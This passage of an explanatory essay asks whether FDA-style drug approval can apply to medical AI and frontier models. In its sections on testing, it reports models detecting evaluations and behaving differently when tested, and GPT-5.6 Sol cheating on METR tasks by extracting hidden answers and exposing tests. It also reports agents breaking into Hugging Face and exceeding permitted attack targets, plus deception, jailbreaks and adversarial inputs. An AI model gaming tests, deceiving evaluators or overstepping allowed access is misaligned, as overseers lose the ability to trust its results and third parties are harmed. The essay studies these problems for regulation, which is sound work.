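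One of his concerns is deliberate manipulation. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, yet Google's image software classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Researchers have used similar changes to make models misclassify skin lesions, and someone might do the same to obtain insurance payments. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this weakness because such images almost never arise by chance. Drug trials offer little guidance on this problem because nobody alters patients' bodies to make a drug fail.

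He also worries about interactions. With *n* drugs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 drugs make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950, before counting larger combinations. Drug companies avoid testing every pair partly by learning which enzymes break down each drug. If two drugs depend on the same enzyme, one may raise the level of the other. Knowing this is useful even when nobody knows how either drug helps patients, but there is no equivalent information for predicting how opaque models will interact.

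Zittrain gives the example of two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs interacted. One program set its price at 99.83 percent of the other seller's, and the other set its price at 127.059 percent of the first seller's. Each full round raised both prices by about 27 percent, and a textbook on flies eventually cost more than $1.7 million. Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the increase by multiplying the two percentages, but with two opaque models, someone would have to run them together to find out.

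Suppose a hospital uses a model that warns of sepsis early, and doctors save the patients it flags. If a developer then trains a second model on that hospital's records, the early signs of sepsis may look harmless, because patients who had them usually recovered. This is the same mistake as in the asthma case, except that a successful AI tool caused it, and it could happen even if each model had passed its own test.

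Zittrain wants a record of where people rely on unexplained models, and he suggests depositing data and algorithms where independent researchers can study them. He does not propose banning these models. His concern is compatible with approving a particular opaque model on good evidence, but it counts against a system in which reviewers examine each product separately and nobody examines their combined effects.

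### What doctors and patients are owed

A common view is that health workers must be able to understand and check a model's logic (found, for example, in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study of cardiovascular professionals). Otherwise, a doctor who disagrees with the model cannot tell which of them is wrong. Some ethicists add that patients cannot choose treatment freely unless they know the reason for their diagnosis.

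Blackman and Veerapen reply that informed consent has never required explaining how a treatment works. A patient needs to know a treatment's risks and likely benefits, and a doctor can describe these for lithium. Doctors also ask patients to consent to treatment for many idiopathic conditions, meaning those with no known cause. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that unexplained models are acceptable when a doctor makes the decision, but find strong reasons against letting such models decide alone.

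They may expect too much of the doctor, since they cite research showing that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. If so, keeping a doctor in charge preserves the patient's right to question a decision and get an answer from a person, but the doctor may not catch many of the model's errors.

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current ideas of explainability do not serve patients' interests. Patients may care more about who will answer for a mistake than about which pixels influenced the model's output. *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* (2025) uses the word "explicability" to cover both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. A regulator can insist on a clear answer about responsibility even when nobody can explain the model.

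### How the FDA clears AI devices

The argument from drugs would be strongest if AI devices had to pass tests like those for drugs, but most do not. Congress created a separate system for devices in 1976, with requirements that depend on risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical studies. New types of device with low or moderate risk can go through a route called De Novo.

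Most companies use a third route, known as 510(k) after a section of the law. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, mostly for radiology, and over 95 percent had come through 510(k).

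A company that makes software for reading scans typically tests it on stored images that experts have already diagnosed. The company reports sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. These results are evidence of accuracy, but they don't show what doctors will do with the software's answers or whether patients will be better off. In drug-trial terms, accuracy is a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of how patients actually fare.

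The FDA has sometimes required more. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic retinopathy without a specialist reading the images. The company ran a prospective study of 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, the kind of clinic that would use the product, and set its accuracy targets in advance. Measured against an expert reading center's grading, the software had a sensitivity of 87 percent and a specificity of 91 percent. The study didn't measure whether fewer people lost their sight.

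Few other devices have had comparable tests. Eric Wu, James Zou and their colleagues at Stanford examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices cleared from 2015 through 2020 and found only retrospective studies, which use data collected earlier, for 126 of them. A later review looked for published evidence on 521 devices and found none for 226 of them, or 43 percent. It found prospective studies for 148 devices and randomized trials for 22.

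Daniel Windecker and his colleagues reviewed 903 devices in 2025. The FDA's documents described clinical performance studies for 505 of them, and 12 of those studies were randomized. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age. A doctor would often lack the information to make the comparison that Blackman and Veerapen recommend.

These counts may miss studies that the FDA's reviewers saw but the public summaries omit, and not every device needs a randomized trial. If a program only measures the size of the heart on a scan, comparing its measurements with those of experts may be enough. That kind of comparison is not enough for software that changes who receives treatment. In another study, researchers linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43 percent of which came within a year of authorization. Devices without reported clinical validation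 had more recalls.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 asks companies to describe an AI device's model design, inputs and outputs, training and test data, and known limitations. The agency also encourages companies to explain a model's logic to users where they can. It does not generally require a full explanation for clearance, much as it does not require a known mechanism to approve a drug.

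An explanation matters more at an earlier stage, in deciding whether a program counts as a device at all. Under a 2016 law, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals is exempt from device regulation if the professionals can independently review the basis for its advice. A company may therefore avoid FDA review if its program's reasoning is visible, but has to submit evidence if the program is opaque. Programs that analyze medical images cannot use this exemption.

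Models also differ from drugs because developers can keep changing them. A new version may improve accuracy overall but reduce it for some patients. In 2022 Congress let companies submit a "predetermined change control plan" with an application, describing the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's proposal for gene editors works similarly.

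Generative AI, which produces new text or images, fits this system less easily. Reviewers can check a tumor detector against a fixed list of correct answers, but a program that discusses symptoms with patients may receive almost any question and word its answer differently each time. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, and Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, a physician, has drafted a bill, the PATIENT AI Act. Neither document has the force of law, so companies must still use the existing routes for products that count as devices.

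### Did approval rules make drugs less mysterious?

The law professor Amy Kapczynski draws a different lesson from the history of drugs, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). She argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. If she is right, today's ignorance about AI results partly from weak regulation. A regulator that controlled market access could make companies produce the missing knowledge.

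The claim is convincing if "how drugs worked" means how well they worked, in whom, at what dose and with what risks. Companies produced little good evidence of this kind before the 1962 law required it. Dietary supplements are a useful comparison because American companies can sell them without proving that they work. Much of the best evidence about them comes from trials the government paid for. One of these trials followed about 3,000 older people and found that ginkgo, a popular supplement for memory, did not prevent dementia.

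The claim is weaker for mechanisms of action, since many discoveries had other causes. John Vane, a pharmacologist in London, explained aspirin's main action in 1971, more than 70 years after the drug went on sale. Researchers found thalidomide's main target only years after its approval.

Britain is a better test because it did not require proof of efficacy until the early 1970s. If such rules were the main source of knowledge about mechanisms, British research should have lagged. But in the early 1960s James Black, working for the British company ICI, developed the first widely successful beta blocker by starting from a theory about how adrenaline acts on the heart. The comparison isn't perfect, because British companies also hoped to sell in America. Still, studying mechanism helped Black find a drug, which gave him a strong reason to do it regardless of regulators.

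Approval rules have probably encouraged research into how drugs work indirectly, because the FDA may accept less trial evidence when the biology is well understood. But companies mainly produce the kind of evidence the regulator requires. The same is true of AI devices, since the 510(k) route rarely calls for randomized trials and companies have run few of them.

The AI Now Institute recommends that regulators require developers to explain how an AI system works, which is more than the FDA asks of drug companies. It also acknowledges that some questions about these systems may be impossible to answer. AI developers have an advantage over pharmacologists because they can inspect every number in a model and repeat an experiment on it thousands of times without endangering a patient. But if regulators ask only for proof of performance, the history of drugs suggests that explanations will come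 mostly from researchers with other reasons to look for them.

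## Whether the drug standard carries over to general-purpose AI models

A program that looks for tumors has one task, and researchers can check its answers against biopsies. But a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer for its user. Some people still want regulators to treat these models like drugs. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called in October 2026 for an approval system modeled on the FDA's. Sky News Arabia quotes him as saying that convincing the FDA a drug is safe takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI companies should face at least that kind of procedure.

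Merlin Stein co-wrote a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, on the FDA's methods. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *An FDA for AI?*, he said that people see the outcomes of both drugs and AI models without deeply understanding what happens inside. But he also said that the FDA's approach works mainly for risks that clinical trials can reveal.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his Harvard colleague Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator may refuse its release based on the results. They argue that this works for drugs because the FDA can identify each product and its maker, knows which harms to look for and how to measure them, and can usually find out if a company tests or sells a drug in secret. They leave open whether AI could meet these conditions,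 since drug companies came to meet them partly because regulators required them to.

Two of these conditions, a stable product and measurable harms, determine how much a successful test proves. Drug trials also depend on three conditions that Carpenter and Ezell discuss only briefly: the company claims a limited effect, the test doesn't change how the product behaves, and the regulator can stop the harm if it approves a bad product.

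### A product that stays the same

A lithium tablet sold next year will contain the same compound as the tablets in the trials, but a developer can change an AI model at any time by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). Other companies can often do the same, or build the model into their own software. Carpenter and Ezell point out that any of these changes can alter the risks, so a regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval.

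Frequent changes to a model also make evidence gathered after approval harder to use. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If reports of AI failures come from dozens of versions of a model, the regulator may not know which versions have the problem.

Even an unchanged model can perform very differently depending on its harness, the software that gives it inputs and carries out its actions. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of AI, showed this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

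With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The two best scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is just as large when the setting is the same:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
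|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI stood to benefit from the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support OpenAI's conclusion that tests rarely measure a model in isolation.

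Many reporters compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only the second score came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this comparison itself. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a large improvement over 7.8.

A regulator could make a more serious mistake of the same kind. Suppose it refuses to approve any model that can complete a certain dangerous task more than 80 percent of the time. A developer tests its model in a basic harness (the software that runs the model), the model scores 63 percent, and the regulator approves it. A customer then runs the model in a better harness, and it succeeds almost every time.

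The regulator could avoid this by approving the model and its harness together. The FDA similarly approves a finished product, so a company that turns a tablet into an injection needs a new approval. This could work for a chatbot that a developer runs on its own computers, particularly if the developer had to describe planned changes in advance, as makers of AI medical devices can. It would not work for a model that thousands of other companies connect to their own software, because nobody can test all the combinations.

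### A claim with limits

The FDA approves a drug for a specific indication at a stated dose, and the company has to prove only the effect it claims. The developer of a general-purpose model makes no comparable claim. A regulator would not know what to measure if the developer claimed only that the model was "useful", and there would be too many uses to test if the developer listed them all.

Drugs are not confined to their approved uses either. American doctors may prescribe them for other uses, as they did with thalidomide for myeloma before the FDA approved that use. But a licensed doctor decides whether the drug suits the patient, and the patient can sue if the doctor is careless. Carpenter and Ezell think drug approval works partly because of the medical profession and the courts, and they note that similar institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

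A limited claim also lets the FDA weigh benefit against harm. It can accept severe side effects in a drug for a deadly cancer and refuse the same drug for headaches. The patient who may benefit is usually the one who bears the risk. With a general-purpose model, one user may get help with homework while another uses the same model to attack a hospital's computers. A regulator would have to weigh benefits to the first user against harm to patients who never chose to use the model.

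The FDA already faces part of this problem with medical devices that use generative AI. In its August discussion paper, summarized in Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency acknowledges that the real limits of such a device's intended use may be uncertain and that nobody can test every possible input. It is considering an approach similar to how medical boards license doctors. A developer would first test the device's knowledge, communication and safety, then confirm that it performs properly in real or realistic clinical conditions.

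A medical license, like approval of a general-purpose AI model, covers a very wide range of work. But medical examiners already know a good deal about people, such as that someone who can diagnose a rare disease can almost certainly also count the tablets in a bottle. AI models often have much more uneven abilities, so success on hard questions is weaker evidence that a model will handle easy ones.

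Connor Dunlop, Stein's co-author, suggested to Hendrix that regulators could divide the work, with existing agencies approving specific applications and a central body examining the underlying models. The FDA would judge a medical chatbot on a medical claim. The central body could concentrate on severe harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, without having to decide whether the model was useful. That task is more manageable, but it requires the developer to prove that the model will almost never cause such harm.

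### Harms that can be counted

Drug regulators usually know what to look for. For example, many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have established blood tests for liver damage and know how often it leads to a transplant or death. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an early draft of the argument, states this condition strictly, requiring that regulators be able to list the harmful events and attach a probability to each.

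Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can do this for frontier models. For some harms, people can describe the event but have no basis for estimating its probability. There may be other harms that no one has thought of yet. Developers look for problems by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but they mostly try things they can already imagine. Financial regulators had the same difficulty before the 2008 crisis. Their stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

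Even for a harm that everyone can describe, the required failure rate may be too low to measure. Suppose people use a model a billion times a day, and one kind of failure is so serious that it must happen in no more than 1 in 10 billion uses. That rate would still allow a failure every ten days on average. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 billion tests without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is no higher.

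| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures this would allow at a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |
| 30 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 |

AI developers have an advantage over drug companies in testing, because they can run many copies of a model at once without hurting patients. If a short test cost one cent, 30 billion of them would cost $300 million, about as much as two expensive drug trials. But tests of tasks that take a model hours would cost far more. Someone would also have to spot a single bad answer among billions, and the tests would have to resemble what users do.

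The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Patients in a trial are nearly independent, since one person's liver failure rarely makes a stranger's more likely. Copies of a model are much less independent because they have the same weights. If an input makes one copy fail, it will probably make the others fail too.

This makes many tests weaker evidence than they seem. A developer who generates a million questions from 1,000 templates may have tested only about 1,000 different situations. If so, a perfect result shows only that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 333 such situations, a far weaker bound than 3 in a million.

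It also means that many copies can fail at once. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event, such as a faulty software update, that makes 1,000 copies fail together. The average is 0.1 failures a day, the same as if one copy failed every ten days. But the events would typically be about 27 years apart, so a developer watching the model for its first year would probably see nothing wrong.

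Deliberate manipulation, which Zittrain worried about in medical AI, makes the estimate even less reliable. Once someone publishes an input that makes a model fail, anyone can use it, so the regulator can learn very little from the failure rate in ordinary use.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, concludes that developers cannot rule out rare failures in every copy of a model. It recommends designing systems so that other components prevent a single component's failure from causing a disaster. If two components fail independently, each once in 1,000 cases, they fail together only once in a million. But if the second component is a copy of the first, it may fail on the same cases, and the combined rate could stay close to 1 in 1,000. The backup therefore has to be something different, such as another kind of model, a simple fixed rule or a person.

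### A test that does not change the result

Researchers blind the patients in a drug trial, but they don't need a similar precaution for the drug itself, because a molecule acts the same way whether or not anyone is recording the results.

AI models can often tell that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like about 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, while guessing would give 50 percent. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

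These figures probably overstate the immediate problem, because the researchers asked the models directly. A model that can answer the question may not consider it during ordinary work, and may not act differently if it does. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may not match a company's traffic. But a regulator can no longer assume that a model will behave the same way after testing as it did during testing.

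Regulators have already faced a product that behaved differently during tests. In 2015 the US government revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them, so cars that passed in the laboratory polluted heavily on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model could learn to behave better in tests without its developers intending it.

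A model can also distort a test by cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it included code in its trial submissions that exposed the hidden tests.

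The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI. Drug trials also have disputes over scoring, for instance about patients who drop out, but an AI model, unlike a drug, can look up the correct result.

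Fewer side effects in a drug trial are good news, but less misbehavior in an AI test may not be. METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the models might only have learned to avoid detection. It added that outsiders cannot determine whether this has happened through ordinary pre-release testing, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

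Outside testers also depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI gave METR confidential information, and in return METR needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff to publish its post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block some of them. By contrast, a drug company cannot decide which conclusions the FDA may draw. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI developers with banks, which report hundreds of measurements to regulators every quarter. More than 60,000 government examiners oversaw banks in 2022.

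### Harm that stops when the product is withdrawn

When Merck withdrew rofecoxib, no new patients were exposed to it. The FDA can tolerate some mistakes because a bad drug usually harms only the people who take it, one at a time, and the agency can act once the injuries become visible. Antibiotics are one exception, because overusing them breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people.

Whether a regulator could withdraw a model depends on how the developer released it. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off within minutes, much faster than the FDA could remove Makena. If the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. Dunlop argued to Hendrix against testing models on the general public because a wide release is very hard to reverse.

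An AI model can be dangerous even if it is kept off the market. A failed drug can sit in a company's storeroom without harming anyone, but Carpenter and Ezell note that someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. They therefore ask whether developers should need a regulator's approval for some stages of development, such as a very large training run, as well as for release.

Testing can also cause harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Unlike the volunteers who may be injured in early drug trials, Hugging Face had not agreed to the risk.

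An AI analyst interviewed by Sky News Arabia would rely on insurance instead of approval. Independent insurers would judge how safe each model was, and companies would have to buy coverage from them for any damage. This could work well for ordinary losses. But Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026, points out that insurance and compensation funds assume that someone can pay for the harm afterward. If a model helped cause an epidemic, the money would run out, and compensation couldn't undo the deaths.

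This problem would remain even if the model were fully understood, because it could still be stolen or copied. But when a regulator can do less to correct a mistake after approval, it needs to be more certain beforehand, which makes it harder to rely on tests alone.

### Staged release, monitoring and better tests

Developers can reduce some of these difficulties, for example by releasing a model gradually, much as drug companies test a compound in larger and larger trials. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations first, but planned to extend access to all paying ChatGPT users within days. A few days can reveal only common failures that show up quickly. If the first group used a model a million times without trouble, the wider public would pass that number in less than two minutes at a billion uses a day.

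A slower release would reveal more, but developers would object to the delay. The analyst interviewed by Sky News Arabia argues that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while an AI model is outdated after six months, so a model approved at the FDA's pace would be obsolete by the time it was released. This is a strong objection to trials that last years, but a much weaker one to a staged release over weeks or months. Even a short delay would still deprive people of a useful product, as Peltzman argued about drugs.

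After release, a developer that runs its own model can record what the model does. This is better than the FDA's system for drugs, which relies heavily on doctors to suspect a side effect and report it. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol with revealing several incidents. Monitoring works best for frequent, limited harms, since the developer can correct the model after the first cases, but that is too late if the first case is a disaster.

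Developers can also build better tests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI created one that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the targets it is allowed to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

That is a large improvement, but what the zero means depends on the number of attempts. After 100 attempts without a failure, for example, the true failure rate could still be 3 percent. The figure comes from the company selling the model, and Astra might behave differently elsewhere if it detected that it was being tested. OpenAI also designed the test around a failure that had already happened, and Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can occur.

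Imperfect tests can still stop a bad release. Sky News Arabia reports that OpenAI recently postponed a new model because tests showed that the model tended to deceive and to exceed its instructions. A failed test is useful even if the model might have recognized that it was being tested, but that possibility makes a pass hard to interpret.

### Looking inside the model

A regulator that cannot fully trust a model's behavior could ask for evidence about what happens inside the model. Interpretability research looks for this evidence, and it is the closest equivalent to studying a drug's mechanism. Researchers look for patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to concepts or steps of reasoning, then change those patterns to see whether the output changes.

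*Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) gives a reason why regulators might require explanations of an AI system's behavior, which is that nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet. If a self-driving car avoids a pedestrian in a test, an explanation might show whether the software recognized the pedestrian or swerved for an unrelated reason. If it recognized the pedestrian, there is more reason to expect the car to avoid the next one. The FDA uses biological knowledge in much the same way when it has to extend a result beyond the patients in a trial.

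Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for interpretability research in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped researchers would eventually be able to examine a model as doctors examine a brain with MRI, and find tendencies such as deception before the model's release. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. As early evidence, he described an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But those teams knew the model had a flaw, while a regulator examining a new model would not know whether it had one.

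Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, also from 2025, he argued that the tools are too imprecise to show that a model is safe. They leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. He did not think studying behavior was reliable enough either, and recommended using both, with interpretability as one of several protections.

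A calculation with invented figures shows why both men could be right. Suppose that 10 percent of new models are deceptive, and that an internal examination flags 90 percent of the deceptive models and 5 percent of the honest ones. Of 1,000 models, 10 deceptive and 855 honest ones would pass. Deceptive models would make up a little over 1 percent of those that passed, down from 10 percent before the examination. That is a great improvement, but it would be far from enough if one deceptive model could cause a catastrophe. Repeating the examination might not help, because the same 10 models could pass again.

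Interpretability may be more useful for a narrower purpose, checking whether a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. Li and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers found internal signals related to this recognition, and strengthening or suppressing them changed the model's behavior on safety tests. A regulator could ask a developer to run the same test with the signal suppressed and compare the results. This would be a rough substitute for blinding and wouldn't require a full explanation of the model. The developer would have to show that suppressing the signal changed nothing else, and outside testers would need access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give them.

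### The Animal Rule as a closer precedent

Ordinary drug approval depends on watching what happens to people who take the drug. A regulator can't assess catastrophic risks from AI this way, because it can't release a model to find out whether someone will use it to start an epidemic. The FDA uses the Animal Rule to handle a similar obstacle with treatments for nerve gas and smallpox. It wrote that rule only for medical products, so the comparison that follows is an inference from the rule's terms.

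The rule requires both animal evidence and a reasonable understanding of how the threat causes harm and how the product prevents it. An AI developer might similarly have to explain how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and how its safeguards would prevent that. The developer would then test the safeguards in several simulated settings, measure outcomes closely related to the real danger, and give reasons to expect the same result at full scale.

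The comparison with drugs fits a model's safeguards better than it fits the model itself. Even under the Animal Rule, the FDA requires a company to demonstrate a treatment's safety in people, but nobody can directly test the safety of a frontier model. The model is more like the source of the danger, while a filter that stops it from giving instructions for a biological weapon resembles a treatment. A developer could test how well the filter blocks such requests.

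Simulations are also less reliable than animal tests. Even though biologists know a great deal about which enzymes monkeys share with people, tecovirimat protected monkeys from a deadly infection but did not make people's mpox sores heal faster. AI researchers have no comparable knowledge of when a result from a simulation or a smaller model will hold for a larger model in wide use. A model may also recognize a simulation and behave differently in it, a problem that animal tests of drugs don't have.

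The Animal Rule also exists to make treatments available for emergencies when people might otherwise die. Releasing a frontier model is seldom that urgent, so a regulator would have less reason to accept indirect evidence.

If the comparison is sound, drugs with unknown mechanisms are a weaker precedent for approving AI models where the stakes are highest. Lithium's makers did not have to explain how it worked because researchers could give it to patients and see whether they improved. When the FDA can't observe the outcome that matters in people, its rules require a reasonable understanding of the mechanism. Developers can't yet explain their frontier models well enough to meet a similar requirement for a whole model, though they might meet it for a particular safeguard.

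## What proposed AI approval systems would require as proof

As of early December 2026, a company did not need a regulator's permission to release a frontier model in the United States. Politicians, researchers and AI companies have proposed many ways to change this, often mentioning the FDA. Their proposals differ on what a developer must show, what evidence it needs, who judges that evidence, and who can refuse or stop a release.

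For drugs, the law specifies all four points. The company must show the FDA that its drug is safe and, through adequate and well-controlled studies, that it has the claimed effect. The FDA must refuse the drug if the evidence does not show this.

### Proposals before 2026

In a 2017 article, *An FDA for Algorithms*, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that would sort algorithms by complexity and potential for harm. The agency could keep an algorithm off the market until trials showed it was safe and effective. His proposal is closer to drug law than most later ones, which require proof only of safety.

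In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would require developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a license from an independent body. *Safe before sale*, Stein and Dunlop's report for the Ada Lovelace Institute that year, would have developers prove to a regulator that their models were safe. In 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that would make the most powerful developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

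All of these proposals left an agency to work out which tests would count as proof.

### A promise of proof and a voluntary test

The Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone, but this changed after Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit old flaws in widely used software. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were considering an executive order that would require such models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release. Federal News Network reported the remark in *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026).

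The order Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires much less than Hassett had suggested. It directs security agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

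The developer can also decline, since the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Under one clause, nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press notes that the May draft had already ruled this out. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, repeated the point on the day of the signing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

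The tests measure how much damage a model could do, but the order does not specify what result would make a model safe enough to release. It also gives officials no power to refuse a model that does badly. Hatheway (2026) objected to an early version of the plan in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

The government also had few people to do this work. Its main testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had carried out 40 evaluations by May. A think tank cited by Federal News Network says CAISI had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024. A company might spend roughly that much on one of the cheaper pivotal drug trials.

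### A ban without a stated test

On June 10, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for binding rules on AI. He wrote that frontier models should go through technical testing and auditing, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that failed. Turan (2026) reports that he compared AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, and wanted regulation modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration.

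Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied even to foreigners in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the controls on June 30, after more than two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

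Most models have some jailbreaks, so the important question was how serious this one was. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the industry had no shared standard for judging that. Anthropic and several other companies began working on one afterward. The government had therefore stopped a release without saying what a developer would have to prove to avoid the same treatment. By contrast, when the FDA refuses a drug, it must base the refusal on one of the grounds in section 505(d) and offer the company a hearing.

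EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

### What the aviation model would demand

Amodei's comparison with airplanes implies a different kind of proof from the comparison with drugs. Under American rules for airliners, a failure that would cause a crash must be extremely improbable, which in official guidance means about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without such a failure, by the rule of three. No manufacturer can do that before selling a plane, so engineers instead work out how each part can fail, estimate how often it will, and calculate the chance that several parts fail together.

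Aircraft engineers can make this calculation because they know how the parts work. London contrasted medicine with engineering for the same reason. A law that closely followed aviation would therefore demand more knowledge of a model's internals than the FDA demands about a drug, and developers could not currently supply it. In the passages Turan quotes, Amodei asks for testing, auditing and high safety standards but doesn't mention this kind of analysis. He was probably thinking more of an agency that can take a dangerous product out of use than of how engineers show that a plane is safe.

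### The FRONTIER Act

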